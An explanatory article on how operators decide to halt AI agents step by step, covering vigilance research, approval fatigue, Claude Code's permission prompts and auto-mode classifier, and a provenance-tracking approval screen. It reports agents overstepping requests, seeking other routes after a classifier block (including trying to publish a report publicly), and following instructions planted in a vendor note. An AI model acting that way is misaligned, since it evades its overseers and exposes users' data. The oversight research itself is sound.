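# How people decide whether an AI agent should continue or stop when they see one step at a time

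## The decision to let an agent continue or stop it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, opening pages or sending files. A step is one action together with the text or result the agent shows for it. Most agents work under some human supervision. The operator is the person who watches the agent and can let it continue or stop it. A halt is any refusal, pause or stop that keeps the agent from going on as proposed. Operators often use a step-level interface, a screen that shows the current or recent steps but not their combined effect on the task. Research on how well people choose when to halt an agent is young, and much of what psychologists know about this comes from older studies of radar observers, baggage screeners and people who monitor automated cockpits.

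### A task that passes every inspection

Take an invented case. A director asks an agent to prepare the results of the yearly staff survey and share them with the firm's eighteen managers, who want to compare departments and to compare newcomers with long-serving staff. The firm promised its staff that their answers would stay anonymous. The agent proposes ten steps, one after another, and an operator approves each:

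1. Open the file of survey responses.
2. Copy the scores and written comments into a new spreadsheet.
3. Add each person's department from the personnel list.
4. Add each person's years of service.
5. Delete the names and staff numbers.
6. Calculate average scores for each department.
7. Share the spreadsheet with the eighteen managers.
8. Draft a covering email.
9. Send the email.
10. Mark the task as complete.

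Each of these steps is correct on its own. The spreadsheet has the columns the director wanted, the names are gone, and step seven sends it to the right eighteen people. But the legal department has two members, one of whom joined last spring, so any manager who opens the spreadsheet can work out what each of them wrote about their boss. The operator should stop the task before step seven runs, because the file is still in a private folder and the mistake takes a few minutes to fix, whereas afterwards eighteen people may have read it.

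At step seven, the operator has to judge whether the step is correct and whether the task should continue. To judge the step, they compare the proposed action with the instruction, and everything they need fits on one screen. Whether the task should continue depends on what steps two to five produced together, on a promise the firm made before the agent started, and on how hard it is to take back a shared file. A step-level interface shows only a file name, a list of recipients and a button, so even a conscientious operator will check the recipients and press the button.

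*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, describes this as a problem of composition, in which a system may permit every call in a sequence and still produce an outcome that its rules forbid. The survey example is a cumulative violation, meaning that the operator can recognise the forbidden outcome only by relating the proposed step to earlier ones. The operator may also have good reason to stop a task that breaks no rules, for instance because the director cancelled the managers' meeting an hour ago.

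An incorrect step is often no reason to stop an agent. If an agent mistypes a folder name, gets an error and tries again, it should be allowed to continue. An operator who stops it at every such mistake will lose a lot of useful work.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

Some operators approve each step. The software shows an approval prompt, which the operator must accept or refuse before the agent's next action runs, and the agent waits until they respond. Others watch a live agent that acts without asking, and they can interrupt it. If they do nothing, the agent continues, so a distracted operator can let the next action run without touching a key, whereas an approval prompt would at least require a click.

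People who review finished work can no longer stop the agent. They can correct the result, undo what is still reversible and report the rest. Their judgments are easier to collect than live ones, and researchers often collect them, but they don't show whether someone would have stopped the agent while it was working. A reviewer who spots the two lawyers in the finished spreadsheet can see the whole result, and might still have allowed step seven when it came up.

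Designers sometimes offer several of these controls together. Zhu and Cai describe Magentic-UI, a research interface in which people can plan with the agent, approve actions, intervene and verify the final answer. They caution that having these controls does not establish that people notice every hazard, understand what they approve or can supervise at scale. Approval prompts can come too often, use overly technical language or arrive after the important decision has been made. In the survey case, the important decisions were arguably at steps three and four, when the agent added the columns that identify people. Operators who answer many prompts also pay less attention to each one, which developers of coding agents call approval fatigue.

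### Where a halt can get lost

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework that models human oversight as a control loop. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others. In the loop, the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides what to do and intervenes. The intervention changes the system, and the overseer then monitors the result. In each round, the overseer can also decide to do nothing.

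An operator can fail to stop the agent when needed at any stage of this loop. In the framework, monitoring alone requires that the right information be available and that the overseer detect it and interpret it correctly. In the survey task, the screen may never show how many people work in each department, or may show it in the middle of a long record that the operator scrolls past. The operator may also have all the facts in view but misinterpret them, reading that the agent has deleted the names and wrongly concluding that the data are now anonymous.

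Even an operator who sees that the two lawyers are identifiable may let the agent continue. They may consider the risk trivial because they believe managers are discreet, or consider it serious but continue because the director wants the file by noon. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Finally, the operator may decide to stop the agent but fail to do it. At this stage, the framework covers whether the overseer is able to act, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and whether an intervention is feasible in the time left. The operator may have no standing to overrule the director, or may find the stop button just after the file has gone out.

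These failures look alike in a log because the agent continued in every case, but they need different fixes. A better screen doesn't help an operator who lacks the authority to stop the agent. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people with the responsibility for preventing harm but no real power to do so. Their framework is conceptual. They tried a template based on it in four domains (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics) and showed that it helps people think through an oversight arrangement. Experiments are needed to measure how often a halt fails at each link.

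### Counting and pricing the mistakes

An operator can go wrong in two ways, and any measurement has to keep track of both.

| | The task should stop | The task should go on |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator halts** | Correct halt | Unneeded halt |
| **The operator lets the agent continue** | Missed halt | Correct continuation |

The two mistakes rarely cost the same. Write p for the probability that letting the agent continue will do harm, c_U for the cost of an unneeded halt and c_M for the cost of a missed one. Continuing costs p × c_M on average, and halting costs (1 − p) × c_U. Halting is the cheaper choice when p × c_M is larger than (1 − p) × c_U, which rearranges to:

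p > c_U / (c_U + c_M)

Suppose that stopping the survey task unnecessarily wastes £20 of working time, and that exposing the lawyers' comments at step seven would cost the firm £5,000 in grievances and lost trust. The operator should then stop step seven if the chance of exposure is above 20 / 5,020, or about 0.4%. At step six, the worst likely outcome is a wrong average that somebody corrects later for £30, so the threshold is 20 / 50, or 40%. An operator who sees a 5% chance of harm at each step should therefore let step six run and stop step seven.

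The calculation assumes that a halt prevents all the harm. A late halt prevents less, so it needs stronger grounds. For example, if most of the managers have already opened the file and a halt would now prevent only a tenth of the damage, c_M falls to £500 in the rule and the threshold rises to nearly 4%.

An operator who applies the rule to one step at a time can follow it perfectly and still run a large risk. Suppose an agent takes forty steps, each with an independent 1% chance of doing harm, and the threshold for stopping it is 5%. The operator approves all forty steps, but the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. At that level of risk, the whole task is worth running only if the loss from giving it up would be at least roughly half as large as the harm.

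Assuming that the risks are independent is convenient but often wrong, because one misread instruction can spoil twenty steps at once. The total chance of harm from forty 1% risks may be as low as 1% if they all share a single cause, and it reaches 40% if the harms never coincide. The operator cannot tell which case applies from the step on the screen. Zhu and Cai apply the same arithmetic to success. If errors are independent, an agent that succeeds with probability p on one run succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k, so an agent that gets nine runs in ten right would complete eight in a row 43% of the time.

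To compare operators, or screens, researchers borrow a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell a signal from noise from how ready they are to report one. The measure is called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(rate of correct halts) − z(rate of unneeded halts)

The first rate is the share of bad tasks, those that should stop, that the operator halts. The second is the share of good tasks, those that should continue, that the operator halts by mistake. The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. An operator who halts 90% of the bad tasks and 10% of the good ones scores 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. An operator who halts 99% of both kinds scores zero, despite missing only 1% of the bad tasks, compared with 10% for the first operator. A low rate of missed halts on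 its own may therefore mean only that the operator halts nearly everything.

A person who refuses everything and a person who approves everything both have a sensitivity (d′) of zero. They differ in their criterion, the amount of suspicion they require before stopping the agent. Changing the instructions or the consequences of mistakes mainly moves the criterion. To raise d′, the operator needs better evidence or a better ability to interpret it.

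The measure d′ becomes unreliable when false alarms are very rare, which matters for agents. Teichner (1972) pointed this out in *Predicting Human Performance III*, a review of experiments on long watches, and rejected signal detection measures for such data altogether. If an operator handles 200 good tasks and halts one of them needlessly, z for the false alarm rate is −2.58. If they halt two, it is −2.33, so one extra halt lowers d′ by a quarter of a point.

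### Long watches

The study of prolonged monitoring began in the Second World War. British observers in aircraft over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines, and they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, by the same distance every second. Twelve times in twenty minutes, or in one movement out of a hundred, it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Some worked for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

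*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after thirty minutes and then declined more gradually for the rest of a two-hour session. Accounts differ on how large this "vigilance decrement" is. Shalev calls it drastic, but Teichner, who pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals, found that the loss with stationary signals was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, partly to tired eyes.

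The results on recovery are more useful in practice. The half-hour break restored performance fully. In another condition, participants waited for a telephone call during the watch, and their detection improved sharply when they received it and heard a message encouraging them to try harder. Telling people in advance that they were entering a danger zone and should expect more signals had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the telephone call as a salient interruption and add feedback on performance to the list of things that helped. Urging people to be especially attentive did not help, so on this evidence, telling operators to stay alert is of very little use.

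Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what declines when people watch for signals over a long period. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers shift their criterion and become more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a real fall in sensitivity (d′). The National Research Council chapter mostly attributes the decline to the criterion, and limits true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks with faint signals, fast events or a load on memory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that more recent studies point to the criterion and to lapses, moments when the observer is not attending at all. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because, as Klein and Feltmate note, a spell of not looking produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, much as a stricter criterion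 would. The difference matters to an operator because improving the display does not help someone who has stopped looking at it.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to agents, because skips of a pointer are simple signals, while an operator reads text. The National Research Council chapter describes experiments with 6 to 36 signal sources in which performance barely declined over several hours, although observers missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, performance declined from the first signal.

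### Rare targets

Mackworth's signals vanished in a moment, but an approval prompt stays on the screen until the operator answers it, like a mammogram or an x-ray of a suitcase. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes brief signals from lasting images and shows how rare targets can be in real screening, with three or four cancers for every thousand women.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to a summary of the experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect was much larger in a game where players looked for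 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

When targets are rare, people typically make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, attributes this to a stricter criterion and a tendency to give up the search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, give more weight to attention. They had 60 participants search for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that mind wandering accounts for most of the misses.

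Some of the extra caution about raising an alarm is justified. If one task in a thousand should be stopped, and the costs are the £20 and £5,000 from the survey case, the operator should stop the agent once the evidence is about four times as likely to come from a bad task as from a good one. If half of all tasks were bad, almost any hint of trouble would be enough to justify stopping. So an operator who has seen hundreds of harmless prompts is right to demand more than vague unease, but wrong to demand much more than the costs justify or to stop reading the prompts.

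The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slowing people down and having two searchers work together. Only one helped people detect more rare targets, which was to mix bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback into the ordinary trials. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that it shifted the criterion and left d′ roughly unchanged.

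### Automation bias and Bainbridge's argument

Unlike a radar screen or a suitcase, an agent usually explains why its step is right. This introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this bias among the main obstacles to overseeing agents, along with anchoring, in which people agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. The paper also cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests.

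People also check less when a machine normally does the job well. A 1996 experiment by Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, summarised in the unsigned study notes *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, used a flight simulation in which an automated system looked after the engines and failed once. Participants who also had to steer and manage fuel detected the failure less well than people who handled the same malfunctions by hand. More of them caught it in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Participants who only had to monitor the engines caught it equally well early and late. This is encouraging for someone whose only task is to watch an agent, but less so for the usual user, who, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, is expected to oversee the agent while doing their own work.

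Lisanne Bainbridge described the general form of this problem in 1983 and called it the "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the task and the less they know about the work's current state. They are then least prepared when they have to step in, which tends to be at a difficult moment because the machine handles the easy ones. Training alone does not solve the problem, because skills fade when they are not used.

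Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper is a position paper, and part of its evidence comes from related activities such as writing essays with a chatbot, so it is not settled how strong the effect is in people who supervise agents. Bainbridge's operators had previously run the plant by hand, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who start a new kind of work with an agent may never acquire the knowledge that oversight depends on. For example, a person who had only ever approved the agent's steps would have had no occasion to learn that the legal department has two members, which someone who had compiled the staff survey by hand in earlier years would probably remember.

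## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the dangerous command most testers approved

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It reads and edits files on a programmer's computer and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to do things like run tests or delete a folder. Until August 2026, it asked for the user's permission by default before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic has since published how often users approve these requests and tested how often they refuse the ones they should.

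### What the user sees

Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes Claude Code's permission prompts, a setting now called Manual mode. Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, shows the proposed action and waits. The user can refuse it, approve it, or approve it and choose not to be asked again. In recent versions, the prompt for a shell command also lets the user approve it and switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions.

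To answer well, the user has to read and understand the command. The command `rm -rf build` deletes a folder named "build", which programmers do all the time because the computer can usually recreate its contents. The command `rm -rf ~` deletes everything in the user's home folder. The two prompts differ by a few characters, but anyone who knows the notation can tell that the second is dangerous. It is a local violation, meaning a forbidden action that the operator can recognise from the proposed step alone. That makes it a much easier case than the staff survey, where the operator would have had to remember what the agent did four steps earlier.

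Many users arrange to see fewer prompts. They can write allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter for a language such as Python. That is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other commands, and the user finds out only afterwards. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

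### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, while the August announcement gives 97%. Anthropic takes these figures as a sign of approval fatigue. In April, thezvi similarly wrote in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that a lot of people had been clicking yes mostly without thinking.

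The percentages alone don't establish this. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect operator, who refuses only that one, approves 99.9% of prompts, while an operator who never reads them approves 100%. Both rates are well above 97%. Users also refuse commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting to run a different test first. The 3% of prompts that users refuse could therefore be mostly correct halts, mostly unneeded ones or mostly changes of mind.

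The rise from 93% to 97% over five months also doesn't show that users became less attentive. Anthropic doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of users and commands, and the agent may have proposed better commands by August.

Claude Code can propose a plan before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single commands. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more than single commands. The 39% figure does show that users are willing to say no to the agent. But a plan contains many choices, and a user can dislike any one of them, whereas there is less to dislike about a command that lists the files in a folder. We would expect a gap like this if people read both with equal care and plans were wrong more often.

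To find out whether people read their prompts, a researcher needs a prompt to which the right answer is known, which means planting one.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the study with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

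Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the command and 143 (13.6%) refused it. With a sample of this size, chance could move the refusal rate by about two percentage points in either direction, so chance can't explain why so few testers refused.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session. They refused about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop in refusals resembles the decline in detection when people keep watch for a long time, and it is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue among people using a coding agent.

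But fatigue can't be the main reason why people missed the command. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved it about 83% of the time, so keeping everyone as alert as they were at the start would not prevent most approvals. Some testers may have already had the habit of approving prompts. Others may have read the command without understanding it, or understood it and assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. In the control loop that Gaube and colleagues proposed, these are failures of detection, interpretation and decision, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

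The decline is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not report how many testers were in the early and late groups, or whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If the timing wasn't random, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, since they get through more prompts, and they might have missed the command at any point.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so nobody can calculate d′, the measure of how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which users in production refuse all prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than chance. Without the actual rate, we also can't tell whether the decline during the session happened because the testers became worse at spotting dangerous commands or because they refused fewer prompts of every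 kind.

The 13.6% may not apply to real users. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports a change it wanted to make, since an agent that doesn't stop for approval can work for hours. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer whose own files are at risk, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and the published account gives no examples, so readers cannot judge how obvious the danger was to someone without a system administration background.

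These doubts affect the exact figure more than the conclusion. If real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them.

### Adding a person to the automated check

Anthropic ran the same 1,053 commands through the automated check that auto mode uses. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused 6 that it allowed. The other figures in the table follow from these by subtraction.

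| | The tester refused | The tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **The check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The person caught almost nothing that the machine's check missed. The check alone stopped 937 commands, and the two together would have stopped 943, which raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The person would have added more if the two had made different mistakes.

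The testers refused fewer of the commands that the check let through than chance would predict. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16, but they refused 6. Possibly whatever made these commands pass the check also made them look harmless to people.

If one command in a thousand is dangerous, as before, people who answered every prompt alongside the check would catch one additional dangerous command in about 175,000 prompts. At five seconds a prompt, that is about 240 hours of clicking. The effort might be worthwhile where a single mistake could destroy a company's data, but few people, if any, could do it attentively.

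This calculation applies to people who answer every prompt and pay as much attention as the testers did. Anthropic did not test people who see only a few important actions and have time to think about each. In March, Anthropic wrote that for a user who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

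The test may also have been easier for the check than real use will be. The planted commands replaced the agent's real next action, so presumably nothing in the user's request called for them, and the check is designed to stop commands that nobody asked for. When an agent oversteps in real work, its action tends to look like reasonable problem-solving taken too far. Anthropic had collected 52 such actions by March, and the check missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the planted commands. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

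### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, the agent reads files and edits those inside the project without approval. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each one. Auto mode also suspends broad allow-rules, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision. The second stage is meant to reduce unneeded halts. In the March tests, it cut the share of ordinary actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. A human operator faces the same tradeoff between unneeded and missed halts, and Anthropic chose a balance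 that keeps interruptions rare.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but, unlike a person at a prompt, it doesn't see the agent's explanations or most of the results that the commands return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A person who reads a confident account of why a command is safe has no such protection against automation bias. Removing the results guards against hostile instructions hidden in files and web pages, but it can also hide relevant facts. If the staff survey went through a check of this kind, the classifier would see the agent adding departments and years of service but couldn't find out that the legal department has two members.

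In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code, which the request doesn't cover. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

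When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and keeps working, looking for another way to do the task. In one incident inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked that step, and the user was asked what to do next. Usually nobody is asked, so auto mode mainly refuses individual steps and rarely prompts anyone to decide whether the whole task should continue.

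The exception comes after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, when auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. According to Anthropic, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. The user, who may not have looked at the work for an hour, is brought back just when the agent has repeatedly tried to do something the classifier flagged as dangerous. Bainbridge's irony applies here. Users who are used to approving prompts may approve this one too, and the agent then continues unsupervised.

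Some runs, such as scheduled jobs on a server, have no person to ask. In the March design, the program ended such a run when it reached the limit. By September, after a small change to the software, the program stopped only the blocked action and let the agent continue the task.

Users can also set limits in ordinary language. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks any deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes the condition has been met. A written deny-rule is safer, because the classifier rereads the conversation each time and the restriction is lost if the software drops that sentence when shortening a long conversation.

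Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for teams. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps in late October. By early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed it as the built-in starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Manual mode is still available, and the same page recommends it for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

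Anthropic has also kept adjusting what remains of manual approval. Users can look up recently blocked actions and approve them. Since 30 October, however, they can no longer approve an action that is too long to read in full on their screen, according to the release notes from Anthropic (2026). This addresses a failure at the start of the oversight process, where users approve something that the screen never showed.

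### Harm in real sessions

Because the experiment can't show whether auto mode leads to less damage in everyday use, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from customers who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

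This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. People who work on live databases have good reason to prefer manual approval, and their sessions would lead to more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe. Auto mode was also new and optional at the time, so its users may have differed in other ways.

A second problem is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual sessions and 3% of the auto mode sessions. At rates of 6.3% and 2.4%, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would involve serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flags each kind, so the comparison doesn't show which mode causes more harm per session.

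Two outside firms tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts on each of three Claude models in auto mode, using hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other content, and none succeeded. This result is limited evidence of auto mode's effect, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks. Neither test included a human operator, so they don't show how the classifier compares with a person.

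### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Many users had stopped approving individual steps long before auto mode became the default. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, based on millions of interactions with its products. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners.

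Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something seems unusual. On that reading, people learn to supervise better with experience because they stop scrutinizing hundreds of harmless prompts and focus on the moments that need their attention.

At least part of the increase can be explained by how users stop a command they dislike. A beginner can refuse it at the prompt, but someone who has switched the prompts off can only interrupt, so interruptions would go up even if both were equally watchful. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often, and people who had bad experiences with the agent may have left before their 750th session. Most importantly, the study counts interruptions but doesn't establish how many were needed or how many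 needed ones users failed to make, so a user who interrupts 9% of turns could still miss most of the dangerous ones.

### Amazon's objection to repeated approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that human approval is not the gold standard companies take it for. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him as saying that people who have to approve an agent's actions again and again do a good job at first, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

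Brandwine attributes this to normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual way of working. His example is an emergency department nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, but responds more slowly after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. Approving commands without reading them becomes a habit in the same way, because the commands are nearly always harmless. Brandwine relies on experience and analogy rather than measurements, and Amazon sells a platform for running agents that includes automated controls of the kind he recommends. But his account fits the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. It also fits the high miss rate at the start of a session, if the testers had already picked up the habit in their ordinary work.

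Amazon instead limits what the agent can do and keeps a named person responsible for it. Fixed rules forbid the most destructive actions, such as deleting whole servers, and further limits depend on the task and what the user wants. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs record which employee it acted for. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is held responsible. According to Clubic, a French technology site that also reported on the interview, Brandwine insists that people still make the decisions, and says Amazon wants to use their strengths instead of making them decide the same thing repeatedly.

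This kind of responsibility may make people think harder before they start an agent, but it doesn't help them stop one that is already going wrong. It could also leave an employee answerable for an action they had no realistic chance of preventing, which is the danger Gaube and colleagues warned about.

Brandwine also says that an agent told not to delete a database looks for another way to achieve the same thing. Amazon got much better results by explaining why the action was forbidden, for instance that it would disrupt a service in use. By contrast, Anthropic says that since a version released in 2026, the agent in most Claude Code sessions receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". If Brandwine is right, the agent is then more likely to try another route, which makes the limit of three consecutive blocks more important.

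Amazon still requires human approval for some work. In March 2026, after a series of outages that an internal briefing linked partly to AI-assisted changes, it began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Senior engineers judge each complete change before it goes into use, so they make far fewer decisions than if the agent asked about every command. Whether they stay attentive will depend on how many changes arrive each day and how many of those turn out to be fine.

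## An approval that looks harmless because the harm lies in earlier steps

Anthropic's testers could have recognised the dangerous command from the prompt alone. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that are harder to judge because the prompt contains nothing wrong.

In the paper's main example, an agent is reconciling supplier invoices for a user who allows it to send only summary totals to the external auditor. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. If the operator approves the request, the auditor receives the data that the user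 wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, like the one in the staff survey. Sending the file to a prohibited recipient would be a local violation. Highlighting the recipient's address may be enough to expose a local violation, but it makes the invoice request look even safer because the address is correct. The operator could open the attachment and see the rows, but the prompt gives them no reason to. Opening it wouldn't help if the agent had calculated correct-looking totals from invoices it had no permission to use.

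Stricter permissions for single actions don't solve the problem either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a confidential document and to send an external message, and does one after the other. The paper classes this as a failure of authorisation, not of the model, because the permissions allow the combination no matter how well the model resists planted instructions.

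### Following a file through the task

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitoring program behind it records each action as an event, with the operation, its actual arguments, the files or accounts involved, the observed effects, and where the data came from. It does not use what the agent says about its own work. In the invoice case, the record includes the agent's selection of the raw rows.

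From these events, the monitor builds a graph of how files relate to each other. A link can mean that one file derives from another, that the agent copied data into it, or that somebody gained access to it. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to z_k, the new file inherits the ancestry L of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

The symbol ⊇ means "contains at least". If the agent puts the raw rows into a working file, sorts it and saves it under a new name, the raw rows stay in the ancestry throughout.

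Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect, such as sending the auditor a file derived from raw rows. It then checks whether the record of the file's history is complete. If it finds a gap, the verdict is "unknown". If it finds none, the verdict is "violation" when the effect breaks one of the user's restrictions and "allowed" when it doesn't.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) connects ancestry tracking to information-flow control, a branch of computer security that goes back to work by Denning in 1976. The best-known weakness of ancestry tracking is that it is too cautious. A language model reads everything in its context together, so anything it writes could in principle derive from anything it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the result as "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every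 label and the labels stop being useful.

In the invoice task, the summary totals that the user asked for also come from the raw rows, so a monitor that checked only where the data came from would flag the correct file too. Hossain and colleagues therefore check a restriction like "summary totals only" against how the outgoing file was derived, which requires a record that distinguishes adding up rows from copying them. Another approach estimates which inputs actually influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) tested one such method on an agent. The method removed 50.0% of the surplus labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes.

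### The approval screen

Hossain and colleagues designed the ledger around four principles. The first is to repeat the user's restriction word for word, so the operator doesn't have to judge the request from memory. The second is to show the exact tool, file and recipient the monitor recorded, and to check again if any of these change after the operator has looked.

The third principle, which distinguishes the ledger from an ordinary log, is that one statement directly above the buttons combines the history with the pending action. In the invoice case, the operator reads that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The fourth principle is that the operator can check every claim by opening the events behind it, and that the screen shows missing evidence as missing.

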